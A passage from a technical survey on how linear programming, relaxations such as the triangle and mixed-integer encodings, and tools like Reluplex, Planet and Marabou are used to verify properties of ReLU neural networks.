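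The formula replaces the two LPs per neuron in the screening step of Xu and colleagues. They note that screening reduces the worst case from 2ᴹ patterns, for M neurons in one layer, to 2ᵀ, where T is the number of neurons that can switch. Their 20-neuron network has 91 cells in the full square but only 8 in a smaller example box. With few inputs, even 2ᵀ is an overestimate. For example, with two inputs and T = 10, the neurons correspond to ten lines, which cut the plane into at most 56 cells, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns.

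Screening is less effective when there are many inputs, because the weighted radii add up. If the weights of a neuron with 784 pixel inputs have an average size of 0.1, changes of up to 0.01 per pixel can move its pre-activation by as much as 0.78, and changes of up to 0.05 can move it by as much as 3.9. Xu and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 0.05, some of their searches visited more than 10,000 cells before finding a misclassified image.

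### One layer at a time

The formula gives the exact range only for the first layer, because later pre-activations are not affine over the whole box. Xu and colleagues' layer-by-layer search can still screen the later layers, because it handles each first-layer cell separately and screens the second-layer neurons again using only the part of the box inside that cell. In their network with layers of 10 and 5 neurons, the first layer divides the square into 20 cells. The second layer could split each of these into as many as 16 pieces, but the final total is only 41 cells.

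The part of a box inside a cell is usually not a box, so an exact screening test there requires an LP. A program can first apply the formula to a box that contains the cell, then call the solver only for the neurons that remain undecided. In the three-neuron network, the cell (off, off, on) is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The smallest box around it has both inputs between −1 and 0. Over this box, the cell's output formula, x₁ + x₂ − 1, ranges from −3 to −1, so the zero level cannot cross the cell. For a later neuron whose pre-activation on this cell is x₁ + x₂ + 1½, the formula gives a range of −½ to 1½, which leaves the neuron undecided. The pre-activation never falls below ½ in the triangle, but the program needs an LP with the triangle's inequalities to show that the neuron is always on.

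SEEV uses boxes of this kind to replace a cell's rows in one of its tests. Zhang and colleagues compute each box with the simplex method, which takes up to two LPs per input. If the test has only one equation, p·x + q = 0, it doesn't need a solver, because the box contains a solution exactly when |p·c + q| ≤ Σ|pᵢ|rᵢ. A facet test adds a second equation, so it still needs an LP, but a very small one. With six inputs and 32 neurons, computing the box takes up to 12 LPs and can simplify up to 32 facet tests. SEEV's published times do not show how much time the boxes save.

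In two dimensions, a program can avoid LPs. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) describes a method that stores the corners of every region and adds the neurons one by one. An affine function on a bounded polygon reaches its maximum and minimum at corners, so a neuron cuts a region only if its pre-activation is positive at one corner and negative at another. The method also works in higher dimensions, but it slows down because the number of regions grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the dimension.

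### How much time did skipping LPs save?

The most detailed measurements come from *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), in which Bak, Tran and colleagues tested a series of optimisations on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. They checked four properties on every network, for a total of 180 instances, with a limit of ten minutes each.

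Path enumeration passes the whole input set through the network one neuron at a time. It stores each set as a star set, which is a polyhedron of inputs together with an affine map from those inputs to the current layer's values. If a neuron can be both on and off over the set, the method splits the set in two and adds one inequality to each half. A neuron that cannot switch adds no inequality, so the method avoids many of the redundant inequalities that a full list for the cell would contain.

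The basic version tests each neuron with two LPs, one checking whether it can be on and the other whether it can be off. Bak and colleagues improved it in several steps:

- The program explores one path to the end before starting the next. This depth-first order finds violations sooner.
- It minimises and maximises the pre-activation, which avoids copying the set for two separate feasibility tests.
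- It keeps one known point of the set. If the neuron is on at that point, the program only has to minimise the pre-activation. A minimum of zero or more means the neuron is always on, and a negative minimum means it can switch. One LP is enough unless the pre-activation at the known point is exactly zero.
- It tries the interval formula before any LP, using the original input box and ignoring the inequalities that splits have added.
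- It computes bounds for a whole layer at once. A neuron that cannot switch on a set cannot switch on either half of it, so the program does not have to test it again after a split.
- It shrinks the box after each split.

The last step also needs no LP. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a split adds x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Even when x₂ takes its smallest value, −1, x₁ can be at most 0. The same holds for x₂, so the new box has both inputs between −1 and 0.

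Each row of this table includes the changes in the rows above it:

| Version | Property 3, network 3-2 | Property 1, network 1-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, two feasibility tests | 578 s | over 600 s |
| Depth-first | 537 s | over 600 s |
| Minimise and maximise | 226 s | 399 s |
| Known point | 117 s | 166 s |
| Interval formula first | 53 s | 159 s |
| Whole layer at once | 40 s | 129 s |
| Shrinking box | 36 s | 50 s |
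| 12 threads | 8 s | 10 s |

The interval formula more than halved the time for the first instance but barely helped with the second. Shrinking the box helped much more with the second instance than with the first. In the second instance, the original box probably became too loose as the splits accumulated, so the formula rarely settled a neuron until the box shrank too.

Bak and colleagues also tried computing the smallest possible box with two LPs per input. This took 59 and 65 seconds on the two instances, compared with 36 and 50 for the simpler method. The tighter box did not eliminate enough later LPs to make up for the extra ones needed to compute it.

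Of the 180 instances, the breadth-first version finished about 90 within the time limit and the depth-first version about 120. Adding the known point and the interval formula raised this to about 145, and the final version with 12 threads finished all 180. In one of the harder instances, a single thread explored 484,555 paths in 655 seconds, about 1.4 milliseconds per path. These networks have five inputs. Bak and colleagues considered path enumeration the wrong approach for larger image networks because the number of paths soon becomes too large.

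More recent set-based work still uses LPs to bound neurons. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) defines a neuron's bounds by two LPs over the star set and splits the set only if the neuron can switch. It also allows unbounded input sets, where the interval formula is much less useful because it gives an infinite range to any neuron with a non-zero weight on an unbounded input. An LP may still find a finite bound by using the inequalities from earlier splits.

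### What changes when a search crosses a facet

Suppose neuron j in layer k has pre-activation g·x + h, and a search crosses the neuron's facet, switching it off. Its inequality reverses from g·x + h ≥ 0 to g·x + h ≤ 0. The other pre-activations in layers 1 to k keep their formulas, because none depends on neuron j's output.

In layer k + 1, neuron i used to receive wᵢⱼ(g·x + h) from neuron j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. It now receives nothing, so its pre-activation changes by −wᵢⱼ(g·x + h). Neurons that are on pass their changes to the next layer, and neurons that are off do not. In every later layer l, the change is therefore uₗ(g·x + h), where the vector uₗ follows the rule

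uₖ₊₁ = −(column j of Wₖ₊₁) and uₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁Dₗuₗ.

The coefficients of the new cell are

Gₗ′ = Gₗ + uₗgᵀ and hₗ′ = hₗ + uₗh.

When neuron j switches on or off, every later row changes only by a multiple of neuron j's row. The first vector, uₖ₊₁, has a plus sign if the neuron switches on instead of off. In Stargalla and colleagues' example with two hidden layers, switching off the neuron with pre-activation x₁ changes a later pre-activation from x₂ − x₁ to x₂, a difference of x₁.

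The same result follows from continuity, without working through the network layer by layer, and this argument also covers facets where several neurons switch together. A neuron's pre-activation has one affine formula on each side of the facet, and the two formulas agree on the facet. Their difference is affine and zero on the whole hyperplane g·x + h = 0, so it is a multiple of g·x + h. *Deep ReLU Programming* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2020) proves the underlying fact that the pre-activations at an input do not depend on whether a neuron at exactly zero counts as on or off.

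When there are many inputs, updating the rows takes much less computation than rebuilding them. For five hidden layers of 100 neurons and 784 inputs, building the rows from scratch takes about 31 million multiplications. After a first-layer neuron switches, computing the vectors uₗ takes about 30,000 multiplications and updating the 400 later rows takes about 314,000, so rebuilding takes roughly 90 times as many multiplications as updating. With two inputs, it takes only about 2.6 times as many. If the neuron that switches is in the last hidden layer, only its own inequality and the output formula change.

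### Starting from the previous solution

A warm start begins solving an LP from the solution of a similar one. If only the objective has changed, the old solution is still feasible, and the ordinary simplex method can continue from it. If a bound has changed, the old solution may no longer be feasible, but the dual simplex method can start from it and pivot until all the constraints hold again.

Within a single cell, the LPs that bound different outputs have the same constraints but different objectives, so once the solver has found a corner of the cell, it can start each LP there. A facet LP changes one inequality to an equation, which amounts to changing a bound, so it suits the dual simplex method.

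Crossing a facet changes the coefficients too, but an old solution that lies on the facet remains usable because the added multiples of g·x + h are zero there. Any point that the two cells share on the facet satisfies both systems with the same slacks, so a corner of the old cell on that facet is also a corner of the new one. The solver can start from that corner and skip the first phase.

Most of the solver's internal data also remains valid. Let a₁ be the crossed row and a₂, …, aₙ the other tight rows that determine the corner, and let b₁, …, bₙ be the columns of the inverse of the matrix with these rows. After the crossing, a₁ becomes −a₁ and each other row becomes aᵢ + vᵢa₁ for some number vᵢ. The new inverse has the same columns as before except the first, which becomes

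−b₁ + v₂b₂ + … + vₙbₙ.

These columns give the directions of the edges that leave the corner. All but one of the edges lie in the facet, so both cells share them. In the Stargalla example, the cell x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ x₁ has a corner at the origin, with one edge up the x₂-axis and another along the diagonal. Crossing x₁ = 0 leads to the cell x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0. The edge up the x₂-axis stays, and an edge along the negative x₁-axis replaces the diagonal one.

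Practical solvers usually store a factorisation of the matrix of tight rows instead of its inverse. They can record the crossing as one more simple factor, as they do for an ordinary pivot, and refactorise periodically to limit computing time and rounding errors.

Hinz and van de Geer use this update in a version of the simplex method that moves between cells. It minimises the output of a ReLU network by walking from corner to corner. When it enters a neighbouring cell, it updates one edge direction and the gradient. In a network with layer sizes n₀, n₁, …, n_L, where n₀ is the number of inputs, each step takes time of the order of

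n₁n₀ + n₂n₁ + … + n_Ln_L₋₁ + n₀².

The first terms are roughly the computation needed to run the network once, and the last is the computation needed to update the simplex data. Changing cells therefore does not increase the order of the computation needed for a simplex step.

Their algorithm is an optimiser that stops at a local minimum, so it may find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists. A verifier could use the same update while visiting every relevant cell. Xu and colleagues' algorithm instead treats every candidate pattern as a new feasibility test. It still avoids most changes to the coefficients by working layer by layer, because switching a neuron in the layer being explored only reverses one inequality.

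### Solving many linear programs together

The simplex method is difficult to run on a graphics processor (GPU), because each pivot depends on the one before. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method suits a GPU better, because it mostly multiplies matrices. To minimise c·x subject to Ax ≤ d, with a lower and an upper bound on each variable, it keeps a point x and a vector y of nonnegative multipliers, one for each row. It repeats two updates:

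x′ = clip(x − τ(c + Aᵀy)) and y′ = max(0, y + σ(A(2x′ − x) − d)).

Here "clip" moves any variable outside its bounds to the nearest bound, and τ and σ are step sizes. The first update changes x to lower the objective and, through the multipliers, to reduce violations of the rows. The second raises a row's multiplier when the extrapolated point 2x′ − x violates that row, and otherwise lowers it towards zero.

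For example, suppose we maximise x subject to x ≤ 1, with x between 0 and 3, so that c = −1, and both step sizes are ½. Starting from x = y = 0, the method gives x = 0.5, 1, 1.375 and 1.5625. The multiplier y is then 1, so x stops rising and then falls, eventually converging to 1. The method generally approaches a solution without reaching it exactly, whereas the simplex method stops at a corner.

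In *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) apply a faster version of this method to many LPs at once. The LPs in a batch share the same matrix A but can have different objectives and bounds. Each new iterate is a weighted average of an extended step and the starting point, whose weight gradually decreases. The method occasionally restarts from its current position.

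The solver stores the batch's points as the columns of a matrix X and the multipliers as the columns of a matrix Y. Computing the products AX and AᵀY then advances every LP together. For one scheduling problem, Blin and colleagues found that these products took the same time for 512 LPs as for 32. When an LP finishes, the solver moves its column to the end and stops updating it.

Bound tightening produces this kind of batch. It minimises and maximises each variable over the same constraints, so a problem with n variables gives 2n LPs that differ only in their objectives. Blin and colleagues tested it on 20 neural network verification problems with 973 to 1,927 variables. These problems do not fix the activation pattern, and tighter bounds make the later search over patterns easier.

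| | Gurobi, dual simplex | Batched method |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | CPU, one LP at a time | One B200 GPU |
| Average time per problem | 379.7 s | 14.8 s |
| Average time per LP | about 126 ms | about 5 ms |

The GPU was 11 to 44 times as fast, with an average speed-up of 25.7. Blin and colleagues equate this to about 26 CPU cores working in perfect parallel. Real cores would do worse, since in three families of their other tests, going from 8 to 64 threads made the simplex code only 2.3 to 2.6 times faster.

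The two methods did not complete the same amount of work, though, because the batched method left about 6% of the LPs unsolved overall. It reached its limit of 100,000 iterations on every problem, and on the worst one it solved 1,800 of 2,416 LPs. Its answers are also approximate, so Blin and colleagues add a safety margin to each bound. The choice of simplex method may have affected the comparison too. Bound tightening changes only the objective from one LP to the next, so a warm start works better with the ordinary simplex method than with the dual method. Gurobi averaged between 496 and 903 pivots per LP, depending on the problem.

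Tightening changed the ranges of only 59 to 168 variables per problem, because Gurobi had already simplified the problems and tightened some bounds before the test. Solving these LPs faster is useful only if the improved bounds shorten the rest of the verification.

The LPs for cells could use the same method. In a network with one hidden layer, these LPs all have the same weight matrix and differ only in their bounds, which set the sign of each pre-activation. A program could therefore test thousands of patterns in one batch. In a deeper network, the LPs for one layer's patterns also share a matrix if the patterns are within the same cell of the earlier layers. The facet LPs of a single cell also form a batch, unlike the LPs in Clarkson's algorithm, which depend on one another's results.

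Blin and colleagues did not test LPs as small as those of a cell with two or three inputs. On their smallest strong-branching problem, where the LPs compare possible splits, the GPU gave no clear advantage over eight CPU threads. On most of the general optimisation problems they tried, the simplex method was faster with 28 threads and a limit of 200 pivots per LP. Cells with few inputs need few pivots, so distributing them among CPU cores is probably better than using a GPU. Bak and colleagues distributed their paths among cores, and the instance that took 655 seconds on one laptop thread took about 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores.

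## What can linear programs prove when the activation pattern is not fixed?

A large network has too many cells to search one at a time, solving LPs for each. The alternative is a single LP that covers every activation pattern at once. Because the ReLU's graph is not convex, this LP has to describe a slightly larger set. A problem whose feasible set contains the true one is called a relaxation.

### The triangle relaxation

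Let s be a neuron's pre-activation and z its output. Suppose that s lies between bounds l and u with l < 0 < u, so the neuron is unstable. Over this range the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its sides give three inequalities:

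z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The third is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). At s = 0, it allows z to reach −ul/(u − l), although the ReLU outputs 0 there.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) applies these inequalities to every unstable neuron at once. Equations defined by the weights link each layer to the next, and a stable neuron needs only z = s or z = 0. The result is a single LP with a few constraints per neuron.

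The LP's bounds are sound, meaning they hold for the real network, because every run of the network satisfies all the constraints. The LP's maximum is therefore at least the network's, so if it is below the forbidden outputs, the property holds. Otherwise, the LP doesn't settle whether the property holds, because its optimal point may include a value of z that no ReLU would produce. The verifier can still run the network on the x from that point, which is occasionally a real counterexample.

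On the square where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the relaxation of the three-neuron network has the upper sides

z₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + 1), z₂ ≤ ½(x₂ + 1), z₃ ≤ ¾(x₁ + x₂ + 2).

All three are largest at (1, 1), so z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 2 is at most 1 + 1 + 3 − 2 = 3, which is the exact maximum. One LP is therefore enough to rule out the forbidden outputs y ≥ 4 without checking any cell.

### A gap of one half

The smallest example where the relaxation loses something subtracts two identical neurons:

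y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

The true output is always 0. In the LP, each neuron has its own output variable, and both satisfy the same inequalities:

z₁ ≤ ½(x + 1), z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ x.

The LP has no constraint that z₁ = z₂, so at x = 0 it allows z₁ = ½ and z₂ = 0, and its maximum is at least ½. The maximum is also at most ½, because averaging z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ x gives z₂ ≥ ½x, and hence z₁ − z₂ ≤ ½.

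Splitting the input range at x = 0 removes the error. When x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and z₁ = z₂ = 0. When x ≥ 0, both are on and z₁ = z₂ = x. Each half gives a maximum of 0. Branch and bound repeats this process, bounding each case with a relaxation and splitting again wherever the bound is too weak.

### Tightening the bounds on each neuron

The triangle depends on l and u, so loose bounds on a neuron weaken the whole LP. If the verifier built the triangles above using only the bounds −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, the upper side would be z₁ ≤ ½(x + 2), and the LP's maximum would rise from ½ to 1.

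Interval arithmetic provides the first bounds. Ehlers then minimises and maximises every neuron's value over the relaxation, which takes two LPs per neuron, and rebuilds the triangles from the results. Blin and colleagues' GPU solver handles such batches of LPs. Suppose a second-layer neuron has pre-activation s = z₁ − z₂. Interval arithmetic puts z₁ and z₂ between 0 and 1, so s lies between −1 and 1. The two LPs narrow this to between −½ and ½, which lowers the largest output the relaxation allows this neuron from ¾ to ½.

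Ehlers also adds the violation to these LPs, so they bound the neurons only over possible counterexamples. Suppose that outputs y ≥ ¼ are forbidden in the example with two identical neurons. If x lies between −r and r, the relaxation gives

z₁ − z₂ ≤ ½(r − |x|),

so a violation needs |x| ≤ r − ½. Starting from r = 1, the first round of LPs narrows x to between −½ and ½, and the second leaves only x = 0. The LPs of the third round have no feasible point, which proves the property without a split. For a general threshold δ > 0, each round lowers r by 2δ, so a threshold of 0.01 takes about 50 rounds. One split settles all positive thresholds at once.

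Ehlers's program stops repeating the process when the bounds change by less than 1 in total, or after 5,000 updates if every neuron has had at least three.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method. Its algorithm gives each neuron a pre-activation variable b and an output variable f. It allows these to violate the ReLU constraint f = max(0, b) temporarily, just as the simplex method's first phase allows variables to violate their bounds, and repairs one violation at a time.

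Their worked example has one input x and two neurons, with b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. The query asks for an input between 0 and 1 whose output is between ½ and 1. All the variables start at zero:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to its lower bound and let f₁ absorb the change | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Repair the first ReLU by raising b₁ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
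| Restore b₁ = x by changing x | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Restore b₂ = −x by changing b₂ | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ | 0 | ½ |

Every equation, bound and ReLU constraint now holds, so x = ½ is a solution. The algorithm found it using only pivots and updates, without fixing in advance which neurons were on.

Repairing one neuron can break another, so the repairs might never end. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs of each neuron and splits on a neuron when its count reaches five. One branch sets the lower bound of b to zero, and the other sets the upper bound to zero. Repairs can find a solution, but Reluplex can rule out a branch only when the branch's linear constraints are infeasible.

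Each split also tightens other bounds. A row of the simplex tableau expresses one variable in terms of others, so their bounds imply a bound on it. Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, these implied bounds determined whether each remaining neuron was active. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the branch has no solution and the search backtracks. If a contradiction found after eight nested splits follows from the first five alone, Reluplex undoes the last three together.

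On eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks, all of which had solutions, Reluplex took between 2 and 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi answered three in a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever a query needed case splits. Reluplex took much longer on harder properties. One of them bounds the network's score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 of 45 networks in about 110 hours altogether, with 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. The deepest nesting of splits averaged 47, well below the 300 neurons in each network. Bak and colleagues' path enumeration later settled this property for all 45.

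### Ehlers's search and its learned conflicts

Ehlers's tool, Planet, combines the triangle relaxation with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions called clauses. The SAT solver chooses states for some neurons, and an LP checks whether the relaxation is still feasible with those states fixed. If not, the tool adds a clause that rules out that combination of states for the rest of the search.

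A clause with fewer neurons rules out more patterns. Planet shortens its clauses with elastic filtering, which gives each fixed state its own violation variable and minimises a weighted sum of the violations. It then repeatedly forbids the largest violation and solves the LP again until no solution remains.

Take the impossible pattern (on, on, off) on the square and add a fourth neuron, with pre-activation x₁ − x₂ + 1½, that is on. With equal weights, the LPs might run as follows:

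1. The first LP returns (0, 0), where only neuron 3 is in the wrong state. Planet makes neuron 3's state strict.
2. The second LP returns (0, −1), where only neuron 2 violates its state. That state becomes strict too.
3. The third LP returns (−1, 0), where only neuron 1 violates its state. Planet makes it strict as well.
4. The fourth LP has no solution.

The conflict involves neurons 1, 2 and 3, so the clause requires neuron 1 or neuron 2 to be off, or neuron 3 to be on. Because the clause leaves out the fourth neuron, it eliminates two patterns instead of one.

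When the relaxation is feasible, Planet minimises the sum of the remaining neurons' outputs. The solution often satisfies many neurons' ReLUs. Planet stores those neurons' states as compatible with the current choices, so it can skip the LP if the SAT solver later picks them. It also propagates bounds through the network after each choice, which sometimes fixes further neurons without an LP.

Ehlers's relaxation seems to matter more than the rest of Planet's design. On 500 problems from a vehicle-collision network, Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical on their own. With Ehlers's inequalities added, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases. However, Gurobi is much more optimised than the open-source LP solver inside Planet, and Planet spent most of its time solving LPs.

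### Binary variables

A mixed-integer program is an LP in which some variables must take whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each unstable neuron a binary variable a and four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ ua, z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force z = s, and z ≥ 0 then requires s ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force z = 0, and z ≥ s requires s ≤ 0. The encoding is therefore exact, and the solver branches on the values of a.

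To get a bound before branching, the solver lets a take any value from 0 to 1. The third inequality then requires a ≥ z/u, and the fourth requires a ≤ (s − l − z)/(−l). A suitable a exists exactly when

z/u ≤ (s − l − z)/(−l), which simplifies to z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper side of the triangle, so the mixed-integer program starts from Ehlers's relaxation. Some earlier encodings replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. That makes the triangle bigger unless the bounds are symmetric.

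Tjeng and colleagues compute interval bounds first and use LPs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. They tested these choices on a digit classifier trained for robustness, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Their full method took 3.52 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent on bounds, and explored 1.91 search nodes on average. Using LPs for every bound raised the total to 7.77 seconds. When they computed the bounds over all valid images, ignoring the limit of 0.1, the average time rose to 57.96 seconds and the number of nodes to 650. That time excludes the 3,593 seconds needed to prepare bounds that all the images could share.

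With these methods, they verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. The methods were also 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that fools a classifier. They attribute the scale partly to the many neurons that cannot switch when the input changes only slightly. The ACAS Xu properties cover much wider input ranges, which may explain why Gurobi did so badly on them.

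*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) applies the encoding to controllers over several time steps. Bounds have to pass through every step, so a loose bound at an early step loosens the bounds at later steps. Sosnin and Tsay found that tightening the bounds before building the program made it faster to solve.

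### What the successors do

Reluplex and Planet are no longer state of the art, but current verifiers combine their ideas. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, pairs a search over Boolean choices with linear programming. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Marabou handles ReLUs through both case splits and relaxations.

Recent work has also returned to learning conflicts, without elastic filtering. When Marabou shows that a branch is infeasible, *PICID* (2025) traces which splits the proof used and turns them into a clause. A smaller proof gives a shorter clause, and Isac and colleagues reduced the size of Marabou's proofs by an order of magnitude on several benchmarks. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from one query in another. This is sound if the new query's input set and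 forbidden outputs both lie inside the old ones. For example, a conflict that holds when pixels can change by up to 0.1 also holds when they can change by up to 0.05, so a search for the largest safe change can reuse it as the limit shrinks.

Selective versions have replaced the full mixed-integer encoding. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) uses a partial mixed-integer program, in which only selected neurons get binary variables. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives extra inequalities from the branching.

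The triangle relaxation is still the usual starting point. According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), leading branch-and-bound verifiers keep the triangle's upper side but replace its two lower sides with one line, z ≥ αs, whose slope α they can adjust between 0 and 1. This lets them compute bounds without an LP solver. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) instead relaxes the absolute value |s|, which is related to ReLU by ReLU(s) = ½(s + |s|).

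### One neuron and all its inputs

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a better solver could improve the triangle's bounds, using more than 22 CPU-years to solve such relaxations exactly. Many faster verifiers only approximate these relaxations, yet the exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between what those verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. The paper calls this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and getting past it requires different constraints.

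The triangle considers only a neuron's pre-activation, and ignores the separate inputs that produce it. This loses information even when the network has a single neuron. On the unit square, the larger of two inputs is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation gives z ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1). At (1, 1) this allows z = ½ and an output of 1.5, but the network's true maximum output is 1.

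Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found the tightest convex relaxation of one ReLU over a box of inputs. For input i with weight wᵢ, let loᵢ be the end of its range that makes the pre-activation smallest and hiᵢ the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at lo and the others at hi. Whenever ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but moving one more input h to lo would make the pre-activation negative, the following inequality holds:

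z ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − loᵢ) + ℓ(I)(xₕ − loₕ)/(hiₕ − loₕ),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Together with the box, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, these inequalities describe the relaxation completely. For the max function they are z ≤ x₁ and z ≤ 1 − x₂. The second makes x₂ + z at most 1, which is exact.

The number of inequalities can grow exponentially. A neuron with 20 inputs can need 1,847,560 of them. An LP doesn't have to include them all, though, because a simple procedure finds the one that a given point violates most:

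1. Measure how far each input is along the way from lo to hi.
2. Starting with the input closest to lo, add inputs to I while ℓ(I) stays non-negative.
3. Let h be the first input that would make ℓ negative.

At the LP's point (1, 1) with z = ½, the second input is at its lo end and the first is at its hi end. Adding the second input to I gives ℓ = 0, and then adding the first would give −1. So the set I contains only the second input, h is the first, and the inequality is z ≤ 1 − x₂. The point violates it because z is ½ and 1 − x₂ is 0. The program adds this inequality and solves the LP again. Sorting the inputs takes O(n log n) time, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a linear-time method.

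They added such inequalities in three rounds for each neuron bound and compared the results with the plain triangle LP. FastC2V, their version without an LP solver, uses one of the new inequalities per neuron where it helps. These are the numbers of digit images that each method proved safe, out of the first 1,000 test images less those that the network misclassified, with the average time per image:

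| Method | 6 × 100 network | 9 × 200 network | Large convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle LP | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) |
| LP with added inequalities | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (9 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) |
| No attack succeeded | 842 | 911 | 831 |

On the 6 × 100 network, the new inequalities more than doubled the number of proofs while less than tripling the work. On both fully connected networks, FastC2V proved more images safe than the triangle LP did, and took much less time. But neither the strengthened LP nor the attack could decide 413 images on the 6 × 100 network.

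### Several neurons together

The new inequalities do not reduce the gap of ½ for the two identical neurons, because each neuron has only one input and the triangle is already its tightest relaxation. Closing the gap requires a constraint that involves both outputs, such as z₁ ≤ z₂. A relaxation with such constraints is called a multi-neuron relaxation.

The earliest example of a multi-neuron relaxation in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) is k-ReLU, from 2019, which relaxes up to k unstable neurons of a layer jointly. For the max function, k-ReLU still gives 1.5 because the network has only one unstable neuron. The two ideas correct different errors, and a verifier can use both.

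Joint constraints take a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons in one layer. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from rules for picking the next split, since both choices depend on finding the neurons whose relaxation introduces the most error. Each joint constraint bounds a sum of the chosen neurons' outputs, corrected for their pre-activations, with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. Two neurons give 4 combinations of coefficients, three give 20 and four give 72. For each combination, the method bounds the sum separately for every on-or-off choice of those neurons and keeps the weakest bound, which is valid in all cases. The joint constraints are then added to LPs that tighten the bounds on other neurons.

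Shmuel and Katz built this into Marabou and used it once, before the first split. With a limit of just under four hours per query, Marabou solved 202 of 344 robustness queries without it and 301 with a partial version. The full version, which computes joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons, solved only 94 because most queries ran out of time. The best choice depends on the network. On one with multiplication and softmax layers, the full version solved all 36 queries and the partial version solved 29.

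Even unlimited joint constraints within each layer do not always give exact bounds. Mao and colleagues construct a network whose first ReLU layer outputs two values, u₁ and u₂. The layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output the layer can produce. Any convex relaxation of the layer must include the midpoint, where the sum is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large.

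Constraints that span several layers can avoid this error, but Mao and colleagues prove that these constraints fail on other networks if they span only a fixed fraction of the layers, such as 90%. The proof separates two parts of the network with layers that copy their input, adding enough of them that no constraint reaches from one part to the other. A relaxation that spans all the layers is exact, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that computing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than verifying it.

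## Why do verifiers of large networks often avoid linear programming solvers?

A verifier that uses the triangle relaxation usually has to solve more than one LP. The LP for the whole network has at least one variable per neuron, and tightening the neuron bounds takes two more LPs per neuron. Each new branch of the search changes the problem, so the verifier may have to solve all of these LPs again. Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons, which would mean solving millions of LPs.

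Solving the LPs takes a long time even for a small image network. In a network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the interval formula gives exact bounds for the first layer, but the other 400 neurons require up to 800 LPs, each with more than a thousand variables. Gurobi averaged 126 milliseconds per LP in Blin and colleagues' tests on problems of about this size. At that speed, one branch takes about 100 seconds and 1,000 branches take 28 hours.

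Bound propagation replaces the solver with matrix products. For the same network, bounding the output once takes about 118,400 multiplications, roughly as many as running the network on one input. Computing lower and upper bounds on all 400 neurons takes about 75 million. A GPU does this in well under a second and can process many branches at the same time.

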